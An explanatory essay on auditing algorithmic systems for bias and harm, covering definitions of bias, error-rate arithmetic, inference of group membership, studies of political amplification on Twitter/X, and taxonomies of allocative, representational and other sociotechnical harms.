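# Assessing the harms of algorithmic systems: from observed bias to categories of harm to fairness criteria

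## What bias, harm and a fairness criterion are

Algorithmic harm assessment means finding out whether an automated system harms people, what kind of harm it does, and whether it treats anyone unfairly. Most of these systems do routine tasks, such as taking down posts that break a platform's rules, cropping photographs to fit a screen, choosing who sees an advertisement, and ordering the songs or videos in a feed. Researchers, auditors and sometimes the platform's own staff compare what a system does to or for different groups, such as women and men or the speakers of two dialects. A measured difference between the groups is called a disparity.

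Someone who finds a disparity still has to work out what harm it could do, whether anyone suffers that harm, and which standard of fairness, if any, the system breaches. People often treat all three questions as settled when they call the system "biased". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, the academic field took off after a 2016 dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its critics and its developer were judging it by different measures of fairness.

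### The senses of "bias"

The oldest technical meaning of "bias" is statistical. An estimate is biased if it consistently misses the true value in the same direction, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy. This need not involve unfairness. Statisticians sometimes deliberately choose a biased estimator because it gives steadier results on small samples.

Bias can also be defined relative to standards other than the true value. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, use the word for any "deviation from a standard", which may be statistical, moral, legal or something else. Their example is the American labour market, where women at the time made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. Both professions are biased relative to the general population. Whether either is morally biased depends on what the distribution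 of jobs ought to be and on how the gap arose, neither of which can be determined from the percentages alone. Danks and London consider the engineering figure more suspicious, given the history of workplace discrimination against women. A developer may even introduce a statistical bias to avoid a moral one. For example, a model that will help to allocate healthcare might be trained on data that reflect the population as it should be rather than as it is.

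In the third meaning, bias is unfair by definition. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This definition excludes random errors and consistent differences that have a good justification. They also sorted biases by origin, and *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella et al., 2026) still uses their scheme. Pre-existing bias comes from social institutions and practices. Technical bias comes from design constraints and the way designers formalise a problem, while emergent bias appears only once people use the system. A single moderation model could have all three. It might learn from the past decisions of prejudiced moderators, truncate long posts before the line that shows they are jokes, and keep removing a slur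 years after its former targets have adopted it as a greeting.

Authors often don't say which meaning of "bias" they intend. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI from four leading venues and found that 155 of them, or 82%, gave no working definition. Even a stated definition does not always help. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, an encyclopedia entry, counts as bias any performance that is unjust, inaccurate "or otherwise disparate" along lines such as race or gender, so the word covers both a proven injustice and an unexplained difference. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, a 2026 paper, criticizes most definitions for treating bias as a gap between the truth and an algorithm's output, which leaves out both the harmful effects and the social conditions behind them. Danks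 and London's advice that anyone who alleges bias should name the standard seems the most practical here, because otherwise a reader cannot tell whether "the model is biased" is a measurement or an accusation.

### From disparity to harm, and from harm to injustice

Suppose a platform tests a new moderation model for a month by recording which posts it would take down while leaving every post up. The model flags posts in one dialect twice as often as posts in another. This disparity is a good reason to examine the model closely before switching it on, but it hasn't harmed anyone yet.

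Most authors who define harm at all follow the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, for whom a harm is a setback to an interest. A harm leaves a person worse off, in something they have a stake in, than they would otherwise have been. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024), in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*, build on this account with some reservations. People can have a stake in surprising things, and people who are used to bad treatment may not notice a setback that is obvious to everyone else. Feinberg also distinguished harms from hurts and offences, which are unpleasant but become harmful only when they interfere with an interest. This distinction matters on social media, where many complaints concern upsetting content, but it is not always easy to draw.

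Harm and injustice can also occur separately. Diberardino and colleagues use "wrong" for unjust treatment and give an example of each. When an automated system justifiably selects an employee for a layoff, the employee may suffer badly, but nobody has wronged them. In the other example, a hiring algorithm at Company A rejects a qualified applicant because of a protected characteristic, and the applicant, who disliked Company A anyway, happily takes a job at Company B. Company A has wronged the applicant but perhaps not harmed them. Feinberg thought such harmless wrongs were rare. Harms without wrongs are common and happen every day on platforms, for instance when a seller loses income because moderators took down a fraudulent advertisement.

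A wrong usually violates a right, so someone who is wronged has a stronger claim on the person responsible than someone who is only harmed. A harm that wrongs nobody may still call for a remedy, as when a properly conducted cancer screening misses a tumour.

The law has its own test for discrimination. Under European Union law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Grazioso and colleagues point out that a statistical disparity does not by itself meet this test. But it can be enough for a court to presume discrimination, which shifts the burden of proof to the defendant. The legal definition also covers disadvantages that a practice would cause but has not yet caused, so an auditor can apply it to a model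 that is running but not yet removing posts.

### The chain from a component to a harm

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, borrow a more exact vocabulary from system safety, the branch of engineering that deals with accidents in aircraft, power stations and other complex systems. This vocabulary divides the chain from software to an injured person into six links. The right-hand column applies them to an invented case in which a moderation model removes one group's posts more often than another's.

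| Link | Meaning | In the moderation case |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A part of the system, such as its data, its model, its output or the way users interact with the output | The model's removal decisions |
| Attribute | An observable property of a component or of the whole system | How removals fall across groups |
| Measure | A procedure that puts a number on an attribute | The share of each group's posts that the model removes: 12% for group A, 6% for group B |
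| Criterion | The standard or threshold for judging that number | The two shares should lie within two percentage points of each other |
| Hazard | A condition in which an attribute is out of bounds and could lead to harm | The platform removes a disproportionate share of group A's posts |
| Harm | An adverse effect on people's lives | A trader in group A loses customers; other members stop posting about politics |

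A fairness criterion is a condition that a measure should meet if the system is fair. The best-known criteria are independence, separation and sufficiency, which differ over which rates have to match across groups. The two-point margin in the table may not be the right condition, since group A may break the rules more often. Many researchers never ask whether their condition is the right one. Of the 791 measures that Rismani and colleagues collected from 257 papers, only 213 (about 27%) came with an explicit criterion. Without one, it is hard to tell from the number whether to act.

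People most often skip the link between hazard and harm. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual of hazard analysis, defines a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions outside the system. If a chemical plant releases toxic material while the wind is blowing away from the town, the release is a hazard even though nobody falls ill. Engineers distinguish hazard from harm because they can control the release but not the wind. Similarly, a platform controls which posts its model removes, but has little control over whether a removed post was an idle joke or the only notice of a funeral.

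Two of the handbook's rules for describing hazards carry over well. First, a hazard has to be a state that the designers never want to occur, so neither "aircraft in flight" nor "the model removes posts" qualifies. Second, the description should not contain the word "unsafe", since its purpose is to spell out what unsafe means. "The model treats group A unfairly" has the same defect, because it doesn't spell out what unfair means. An auditor could check a more specific description, such as "the model removes innocent posts by group A at twice the rate for group B".

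The conditions outside an algorithmic system are largely social, hence the word "sociotechnical". In *Identifying Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks. They sort sociotechnical harms into representational, allocative, quality-of-service, interpersonal and social system harms, and describe them as adverse experiences that arise from the technology together with the power relations around it. The same output can therefore do different harm in different settings. In *Algorithmic bias*, Fazelpour and Danks (2021) imagine a university that predicts which students will succeed, measuring success by first-year grades. If minority students face extra obstacles in their first year, using the prediction for admissions may shut some of them out, while using the same code to decide who gets extra support may benefit them.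 The harm also depends on the individual. A medical system that gives no reasons for its diagnosis may not trouble most patients, but Diberardino and colleagues note that a patient who has faced discrimination in healthcare may lose trust and abandon the treatment.

### Classifiers, rankings and error rates

Most of the systems at issue either classify or rank. A classifier uses the observable features of a case, such as the words of a post, to guess something that can't be observed directly, such as whether the post breaks the rules. *Classification*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes the usual method. The system computes a score, such as a number between 0 and 1, and then applies a threshold, for instance by removing every post that scores above 0.8. A ranking system needs no threshold because it just sorts the items by score, highest first. Every item stays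 available, but its position determines its exposure, meaning the attention it can expect, and a video in four-hundredth place can expect almost none.

Classifiers make two kinds of mistake, and the rates that describe them are easy to confuse. In an invented example, 200 of 1,000 posts break the rules. The model removes 160 of those 200, along with 80 of the 800 posts that follow the rules.

| | Removed | Left up | Total |
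|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Innocent | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of posts that truly break the rules: 200/1,000 = 20%. It is a property of the posts and would be the same with any other model, or with none. The main rates that describe the model's performance are conditional probabilities, in which the upright bar means "given that":

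- True positive rate (or recall) = P(removed | breaks the rules) = 160/200 = 80%. The other 20% is the false negative rate, the share of rule-breaking posts that stay up.
- False positive rate = P(removed | innocent) = 80/800 = 10%.
- Precision = P(breaks the rules | removed) = 160/240 = 66.7%.

The false positive rate and precision both reflect the same 80 mistakes, but they use different denominators and matter to different people. Someone who posts something innocent runs a 10% risk of losing it. A moderator reviewing the removed posts will find that one in three (80/240) should have stayed up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defines the false positive rate as mistaken positives divided by everything the system flagged, which here would give 33.3%. Under the standard definitions, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use, that figure is the false discovery rate. Because sources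 differ, the denominator is worth checking whenever a study reports a "false positive rate".

Overall accuracy is less informative than it looks. The model gets 160 + 720 = 880 posts right, an accuracy of 88%, but a model that removed nothing would score 80% because 80% of the posts are innocent.

Precision also depends on the base rate. If only 50 of the 1,000 posts broke the rules and the model kept its true positive rate of 80% and its false positive rate of 10%, it would remove 40 offending posts and 95 innocent ones. Its precision would drop to 40/135, or 29.6%.

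The platform can change the error rates by moving the threshold. With a stricter threshold, the model might remove only 120 of the 200 offending posts and 24 of the 800 innocent ones. The false positive rate falls from 10% to 3% and precision rises to 83.3%, but 80 offending posts now stay up, compared with 40 before. All of these figures assume that someone has correctly decided which posts break the rules. A human reviewer usually makes that decision, and the reviewer's judgement may be biased.

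An assessor first establishes that outcomes differ between groups, then asks what kind of harm the difference could do and checks whether people suffer it. The assessor then chooses a fairness criterion that fits the harm and works out what it would prove if the system met or breached that criterion. The assessor has a sound basis for setting a threshold or choosing a remedy only after these steps.

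## Establishing that outcomes differ between groups

Before collecting data, an assessor has to decide what counts as the system, which groups to compare, which outcome to record and what to compare it with. These decisions affect the size of a disparity, and sometimes whether there is one.

### Setting up the comparison

What a person sees on a social media platform depends on the ranking model, whom they follow, which posts moderators have removed and which advertisers have paid. Auditors of "the algorithm" should state which of these factors they cover, because each calls for a different remedy.

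Comparing narrower groups can reveal more problems, since a system may work well for women on average and badly for older women from one minority. But narrower groups are also smaller, and in a group with 20 posts a single extra removal raises the removal rate by five points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* warns that a fixed threshold for acceptable gaps flags noise in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. It recommends a statistical test adapted to each group's size and an estimate of the smallest gap that the sample could reveal. If the data could not have revealed a gap of ten points, a finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that no such gap exists.

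The choice of outcome can matter just as much. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) estimates the effects of interventions such as a 2021 update that made political and civic news less visible. The share of political posts in people's feeds changed immediately and by a large amount, while the number of political posts barely changed. An auditor who recorded only one of these outcomes would have missed this difference.

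Finally, attributing a disparity to an algorithm requires a suitable comparison. If a job advertisement reaches fewer women than men, the delivery algorithm may be responsible, but women may also have been more expensive to reach that day, or fewer of them may have been online. Auditors therefore run two advertisements at the same time for the same audience, such as one for a job held mostly by men and one for a job held mostly by women. Market conditions affect both, so a difference in the share of women each one reaches points to the algorithm. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) calls this the only known way for outsiders to isolate the algorithm's role.

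### Where the data come from

| Source of data | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Platform records | What real users saw, on a large scale | They don't show what users would have seen under another system, and outsiders rarely get access |
| Randomised experiment by the platform | The effect of a feature on real users | The platform decides what to test and what to publish |
| Recruited users who donate data or change their settings | What real people saw, and how they responded | Recruitment is costly, and volunteers may be unusual |
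| Automated test accounts | How the system responds when the auditor changes one thing | The accounts are not people, so nobody's reactions are on record |

Automated accounts, or "sock puppets", usually follow a script, such as liking every third video. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced the script with a language model. They wrote 14 personas based on US census data and a survey of political types, and ran 80 accounts for each persona on X (formerly Twitter). The model read each post and decided whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

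This setup separates what a user is from what a user does. A real 25-year-old and a real 55-year-old differ in their stated age but also in what they click on, so a comparison of their feeds mixes the two. Morosini's team kept the persona fixed and changed only the age, gender or location that the platform could see. If π is the persona's way of behaving, S the visible signal and Y an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, they estimated

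Δ = E[Y | S = 55, π] − E[Y | S = 25, π].

E is the expected value. The team argues that any biases of the language model cancel out because the same model runs both accounts. That is reasonable for this comparison, but the agent may still not behave like a real 55-year-old.

### When group membership is unknown

Auditors often don't know who belongs to which group. A few US states publish voter lists that include race, and some platforms ask users to identify themselves. Airbnb had people judge the perceived race of its users from names and photographs. Otherwise auditors infer membership, most commonly with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to group r from their surname s and place of residence g:

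P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all groups).

The formula assumes that surname and residence are independent within each group, which fails when, for instance, relatives live near each other. The larger problem is that its errors may be related to the outcome. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a lender that approves everyone in a rich neighbourhood and nobody in a poor one.

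| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Rich neighbourhood | 70 applicants, all approved | 30 applicants, all approved |
| Poor neighbourhood | 30 applicants, none approved | 70 applicants, none approved |

The true approval rates are 70% and 30%, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood gets 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points. If the auditor instead uses the probabilities as weights, counting each applicant from the rich neighbourhood as 0.7 of a member of group a and 0.3 of a member of group b, the result is the correct 40 points, but only because neighbours here have the same chance of approval whatever their group. In a second example, the lender favours group b within each neighbourhood. The true gap is 10 points, but the majority rule gives 46 and weighting gives about 18. On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that assigning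 people to a group generally exaggerated the gap, while weighting tended to understate it.

Imana and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, errors in inferring race always hide some of the skew between paired advertisements and never create one where none exists. When they tested BISG on North Carolina voter records, about 47% of the people it labelled Black were white, and 14% of those it labelled white were Black. Suppose an algorithm shows one advertisement to 8.7% of Black users and 11.3% of white users, and a neutral one to 10% of both. In an audience divided evenly between Black and white users, 43.5% of the first advertisement's viewers are Black, a skew of 6.5 points. If half of the people labelled Black are white and 15% of those labelled white are Black, the measured skew shrinks to about 2 points, which a small audit could easily miss. Imana's team also showed how to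 correct the result using known error rates, but they tested the correction only on simulated advertisements.

The direction is less predictable when auditors put inferred race into a regression, as US regulators have done in lending cases. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows that each group's estimated effect becomes a mixture of the true effects of several groups, which pulls estimates towards the majority even when most labels are right. But labelling errors correlated with neighbourhood wealth can have the opposite effect, and in the paper's data on car insurance premiums, the measured disparities could be too small or too large. The safest course is to obtain true group membership for a sample from the same population, estimate the error rates there and report a range instead of a single figure.

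### Where the disparity comes from

Measuring a disparity accurately doesn't show what caused it. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes a researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She adds records of more women, and the model improves. A colleague whose hiring model gives women low ratings tries the same thing, but it doesn't help. The heart attack model had been trained on too few women, while the hiring model had been trained on human ratings that undervalued women, so adding more of those ratings repeated the problem.

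Suresh and Guttag distinguish seven sources of bias over the life of a system. The table adds an image search example from an earlier draft, *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), and a ration shop example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which still uses the scheme. They deliberately offer no checklist of remedies, so the last column lists only starting points.

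| Source | How it arises | Example | Where a remedy might start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | The data are accurate, but the world they describe is unjust | Women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018, so an image search for "CEO" that mirrors reality shows mostly men | Sample the data so that they do not mirror the world |
| Representation | The data contain too few examples of some people | About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a standard dataset, came from the US and 1% from China | Collect data from the missing groups |
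| Measurement | A stand-in for the real quantity fits some groups worse | Arrests stand in for crime, although police watch minority communities more closely | Change the label or how people assign it |
| Aggregation | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | Software reads a local rapper's lyrics in young Chicagoans' tweets as aggression | Let the model take group differences into account |
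| Learning | A design choice widens a gap | A model compressed to save space keeps common features and loses rare ones | Change the training objective |
| Evaluation | The test data or the metric hide poor performance | Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks | Build better test data and report results by subgroup |
| Deployment | People use the system in conditions or for purposes that its designers did not plan for | Ration shops in India scan the worn fingerprints of manual labourers | Test on site and provide for exceptions |

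Several of these can affect a system at once, and they interact. For instance, compressing a model does the most harm to groups that were already underrepresented in the data.

Measurement bias can also mislead the auditor. If moderators wrongly remove posts in one dialect and the auditor treats their decisions as correct, a model that copies the moderators' prejudice will appear to make few mistakes.

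### When equal performance is the wrong expectation

Auditors commonly compute accuracy or error rates separately for each group and treat any gap as a sign of unfairness. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that this can mislead even when the data are plentiful and representative. The best possible model will often perform unequally across groups because some groups have more cases that are hard to predict.

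A hypothetical moderation model judges every clear-cut post correctly. Of the ambiguous posts, 40% break the rules, regardless of who wrote them, and nothing in the text shows which ones. The most accurate policy is to leave all the ambiguous posts up, which is correct for 60% of them. If 80% of group A's posts and 50% of group B's are clear-cut, accuracy is 92% for A and 80% for B. This gap exists even though the model treats identical posts the same way and no other model could be more accurate with the same information.

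Pfohl's team calls this covariate shift, meaning that the groups differ in their mix of cases but a given case has the same chance of breaking the rules in either group. The auditor can check this by reweighting group A's posts to match group B's mix. With half the posts clear-cut and half ambiguous, group A's figure becomes 80%, and the gap disappears.

Expectations differ under other causal assumptions. Under outcome shift, the chance that the same words break the rules depends on the group, as when a slur is an insult from outsiders but a greeting among friends. Reweighting by content won't remove that gap, and a model with no information about the speaker will misjudge at least one group. Under label shift, one group breaks the rules more often, but rule-breaking posts look alike in both groups, and so do innocent ones. A model that ignores group membership should then have equal false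 positive rates, so label shift alone can't explain a gap in those rates.

In tests on US census data, differences in people's recorded characteristics explained more of the gaps in predicting income than of those in predicting enrolment in public health insurance. An auditor therefore can't assume that the same adjustment will work for two tasks, even when their data are similar.

A serious weakness of reweighting is that it can hide harm that falls mainly on one group. Suppose the model above got only 30% of ambiguous posts right in both groups because its developers had trained it on too few of them. The gap would still vanish after reweighting, even though group B would suffer most of the harm from the model's errors. An auditor should therefore report the raw gap alongside the adjusted one. Reweighting is also appropriate only if the difference in the mix of cases is acceptable, which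 it may not be if past discrimination produced it.

The way posts are selected for review can also distort the comparison, because many platforms review mainly the posts that users report. If people report group B's innocent posts more readily than group A's, the reviewed posts misrepresent both groups, and a model that looks accurate on them may do poorly on the rest. Pfohl and colleagues show that computing error rates separately for each group and reweighting the data are both unreliable here without assumptions about how cases entered the data. A random sample that includes unreported posts would be more useful than a more sophisticated test.

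### Political amplification on Twitter and X

In 2016 Twitter began ranking tweets, partly by how likely the reader was to like, share or answer them, instead of showing them in reverse chronological order. It kept a random 1% of accounts on the old timeline, which provided an unusually good opportunity to measure a disparity. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021) compared this control group, which included nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random 4% who had the ranked timeline.

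They counted a user as reached if at least half of a tweet stayed on the screen for half a second, and defined

amplification = (share of ranked-timeline users reached ÷ share of control users reached) − 1.

If a party's tweets reach 10% of the control group and 25% of other users, its amplification is 150%. The team applied this measure to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries between April and August 2020. Ranking amplified the mainstream right significantly more than the mainstream left in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain and Canada. In Germany the difference was not significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones.

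But when the team measured each politician separately, party membership made no detectable difference. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each reader once. For example, two parties might each have two politicians, all of whom go from 100 readers to 200 under ranking. If the first party's politicians used to share the same 100 readers and now have separate audiences, the party's reach rises from 100 to 400. If the second party's politicians used to have separate audiences and now share the same 200 readers, its reach stays at 200.

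The experiment was large but had flaws. Users in the control group still saw tweets that others had found through ranking and passed on, which probably made the measured effects too small. Twitter also used the experiment to improve its ranking, so the ranking being tested kept changing. The results for news media depended on who classified the outlets as left or right.

Twitter has since changed its owner, name and algorithm, so the 2020 figures are out of date. Later researchers had to work without the company's help. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) audited the platform with recruited users and measured an account's amplification as the number of its tweets in their ranked timelines minus the number in their chronological ones. Elon Musk, the new owner, had the highest amplification by a wide margin.

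In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid X users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Of these users, 4,965 completed the study. Several hundred also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one. The corresponding shares were 32.0% and 33.0% for liberal posts, and 26.7% and 11.3% for posts by news organisations.

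Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became somewhat more conservative in their views on policy priorities, the investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party allegiance did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, probably in part because people kept following the activists they had discovered through it. An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can therefore miss its influence. But the two groups had chosen different feeds beforehand, and unmeasured differences between them may explain some of the difference in effects.

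Morosini and colleagues ran their AI agents on X in November 2024, just after the US presidential election. The algorithmic feed again favoured right-leaning content, along with toxic and polarising posts, and it showed right-leaning agents less left-leaning content than the chronological feed did. Changing an account's apparent age, gender or location had almost no effect on average, but it shifted the feeds of particular personas in different directions.

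The tilt to the right has appeared in three studies with different methods and is about as well established as a disparity on a platform can be. Yet it is hard to say who is worse off. Canada's Liberals gained 43% over a chronological timeline but lost ground to the Conservatives. The chronological timeline is not a neutral standard either, since it favors whoever posts most often. Users may also have an interest at stake, but a change of opinion is not in itself a setback, and much depends on whether accurate or misleading posts caused it.

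The measurements also don't establish what a fair feed would look like. Twitter failed in 2020 if every party should get the same amplification, but the same data show no failure if the standard is that party should make no difference to an individual politician's amplification. In 2023, the algorithm gave conservative posts the larger boost, which is a bias to the right if boosts should be equal. But liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by roughly two to one in both feeds, which is a bias to the left if shares should be equal.

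## Assigning a disparity to a category of harm

The larger boost that X's algorithm gave to conservative posts could harm liberal politicians, who lose part of their potential audience, or readers, who may end up worse informed. An assessor would count readers and perhaps votes to check for harm to the politicians, but would have to test what readers know to check for harm to them. Categories of harm help an assessor decide what to look for and notice possibilities that are easy to overlook.

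### Allocative and representational harm

Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach introduced the best-known distinction in a 2017 conference paper, *The Problem With Bias*. A system causes allocative harm when it withholds resources or opportunities, such as loans or jobs, from a group. It causes representational harm when it depicts a group unfavourably, demeans it or fails to recognise that it exists.

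The distinction was a response to research that concentrated on allocation. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) calls this focus "a primarily economic view" of harm, concerned with who gets a loan or goes to prison. In *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023), Katzman, Wang and colleagues, including Barocas and Wallach, describe what this view omits. An image search for "doctor" that returns mostly men doesn't deny anyone a job, but it can influence what people believe about women and therefore women's standing in society. The harm falls on women as a group, including those who have never used the search engine.

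In a keynote the same year, Crawford described allocative harms as immediate, discrete and easy to quantify, and representational harms as long-term, diffuse and hard to formalise. (*bias i*, a web page on algorithmic bias, reproduces the comparison.) This fits typical cases such as a refused loan and a stereotyped picture, but allocative harms can also be gradual and hard to notice. A video creator who loses a few viewers every week may not notice for a year. Crawford also argued that the biases behind representational harm underlie every allocative harm, which seems too strong. A job advertisement can reach fewer women simply because it costs more to show it to them, regardless of anyone's beliefs about women.

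Katzman and colleagues thought that image and language systems were less prone to allocative harm because organisations don't typically use them to hand out opportunities. That reasoning applies less to language models that assess job applicants. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (Bhandari, 2025) describes a study in which such models scored interview transcripts from Indian job seekers lower than those from British job seekers. Changing the names to suggest another caste or religion made no difference. The gap came from linguistic style, such as vocabulary and sentence complexity.

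*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) defines allocative harm as an unfair allocation of resources or opportunities, so anyone who adopts this definition must decide whether an allocation is unfair before calling it an allocative harm. It is easier to record the loss first and judge its fairness separately.

It is also unclear when a representational harm has occurred. Blodgett and colleagues want researchers to treat such harms as serious in their own right, not just as a step towards lost jobs, but this doesn't make every stereotyped output a harm. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2025 proposal by Corvi and colleagues, which uses the philosophy of language to separate a system's act of producing an output from the effect on the world. On this view, only the effect is a harm, so a demeaning caption that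 nobody reads is a hazard.

### The five categories

Shelby and colleagues kept these two categories and added three. They found their 172 sources by searching a database of computing research, following up citations and looking through the publications of non-governmental and professional organisations. Two researchers separately recorded how each source described harm, and the team then grouped the descriptions into themes in three rounds. Definitions of representational, allocative and quality-of-service harms were already largely consistent across the sources. The interpersonal and social system categories emerged during the sorting and are probably less settled.

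Between April and September 2022, the team also walked product managers, software engineers, policy researchers and ethicists through the taxonomy and revised its wording in response to their comments. These people came from the team's own networks. Their comments are good evidence that practitioners can find a use for the taxonomy, but they don't show whether two practitioners would classify the same case the same way.

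| Category | What happens | Sub-types | Example from a platform or similar system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reinforces beliefs that place some groups below others | Stereotyping; demeaning; erasing (leaving a group out systematically); alienating (ignoring a membership that matters to someone); denying people the chance to identify themselves; reifying categories (treating them as natural and fixed) | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns mostly images of Black women |
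| Allocative | A system withholds information, opportunities or resources from marginalised groups | Opportunity loss; economic loss | Software strips advertising income from queer creators' videos because of ambiguous words in the titles |
| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups | Alienation; increased labour; loss of the service or its benefits | Speech recognition has a word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers |
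| Interpersonal | A technology damages relations between people, or someone's sense of self and control | Loss of agency; technology-facilitated violence; diminished health and well-being; privacy violations | A user who has had a miscarriage keeps seeing advertisements for maternity clothes |
| Social system | A technology damages society on a large scale | Information harms; cultural harms; political and civic harms; socio-economic harms; environmental harms | Automated accounts create the illusion that many people share an opinion |

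Alienation appears under two headings. An automatic photo description can alienate people by leaving out their membership of a group, and a voice assistant can alienate them by failing to recognize their speech. The interpersonal category is broader than its name suggests, because it includes harms that involve no other person. For example, the maternity advertisements come from an advertising system and distress the user.

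Shelby and colleagues restrict allocative harm to historically marginalised groups and to areas that affect material well-being, such as housing, work and healthcare. Under this definition, Canada's Liberals would not have suffered allocative harm from Twitter's ranking, even though they gained less from it than the Conservatives did. An assessor can reasonably drop the restriction, since any group that loses an audience loses an opportunity, but should say so.

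### From a disparity to a category

An assessor who begins with the list of categories may settle on whichever one resembles a familiar case. Describing the suspected harm in ordinary words first makes this less likely. Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state what kinds of system behaviour are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why. With time added, this becomes a short procedure:

1. Name the people affected, including people who never use the system but whom it describes, ranks or influences.
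2. Say what they lose, such as income, time, privacy or the respect of others. If there is nothing to put here, the assessor has found a disparity but has no reason yet to suspect a harm.
3. Describe the mechanism, meaning each step between the system's output and the loss. Other people's decisions usually come somewhere in the middle.
4. Estimate how long the loss takes to appear, and whether one incident is enough to cause it.
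5. Choose the category whose definition fits this account. There may be more than one.

Suppose that women have 40% of the suitable profiles on a professional networking site, but only 15% of the profiles on the first page of results when recruiters search for "software engineer". The harm could plausibly be described in at least three ways.

| | Allocative | Representational | Quality-of-service |
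|---|---|---|---|
| People affected | Women engineers on the site | Women in general | Women engineers on the site |
| Loss | Interviews and jobs | Standing as competent engineers | Time and money |
| Mechanism | Recruiters contact people on the first page and rarely look further | People who see page after page of men come to think of engineering as men's work | The software misreads profiles with career breaks, so women rewrite them or pay for promotion |
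| Time | Weeks or months | Years | From the day they join |
| Sub-type | Opportunity loss | Stereotyping or erasing | Increased labour |
| Evidence to collect | Messages, interviews and offers under the current ranking and under a randomised one | Beliefs of people who saw these results and of people who saw a balanced page | Hours, edits and payments by women and men with similar careers |

Each of these harms can occur without the others. If the specialism is so rare that recruiters read all 60 results, women may lose no interviews, but the first page still presents engineering as a male profession. If the site hides names and photographs, the page no longer conveys gender, but women near the bottom still miss out on interviews. The software might also misread career breaks so badly that women spend their evenings rewriting their profiles until the ranking gap closes, and an auditor who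 measured only the ranking would find nothing wrong.

Blodgett and colleagues describe a real case with the same structure. Several studies had found that software for detecting toxic language scores tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. The scores might give people a worse opinion of the dialect, which would be a representational harm. They might lead platforms to remove more of its speakers' tweets, which would deprive those speakers of a place to talk and is best classed as an allocative harm. Or speakers might put effort into changing how they write, and this increased labour would be a quality-of-service harm. Earlier studies of the dialect had reported only that language software performed worse on it.

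Some sub-types need a more detailed account. Erasure is difficult to establish because the assessor has to show that something is missing, and almost every output leaves something out. Liu and colleagues reviewed how several disciplines use the term and concluded that a claim of erasure should specify six things. Applied to the networking site, they are:

- the target, meaning who or what the system erases: women engineers;
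- the place to look for it: the first page of results;
- the background conditions, a social or historical pattern that the output should not continue: the exclusion of women from engineering;
- the base knowledge, meaning the information that the output ought to reflect: all profiles that match the search;
- an alternative that would continue the pattern less: a page on which women have 40% of the places;
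- the de-emphasis, meaning how the target recedes in comparison with the alternative: women are fewer and further down.

The base knowledge often determines whether a disparity counts as erasure. If no women engineers had joined the site, its search results could hardly have erased them, and the assessor should look instead at how the site attracts members. But people can disagree about what an output ought to reflect. Liu and colleagues give the example of a general question-answering system trained only on English text. Its users may still expect its answers to cover traditions described mainly in other languages, and may call it erasure when they don't.

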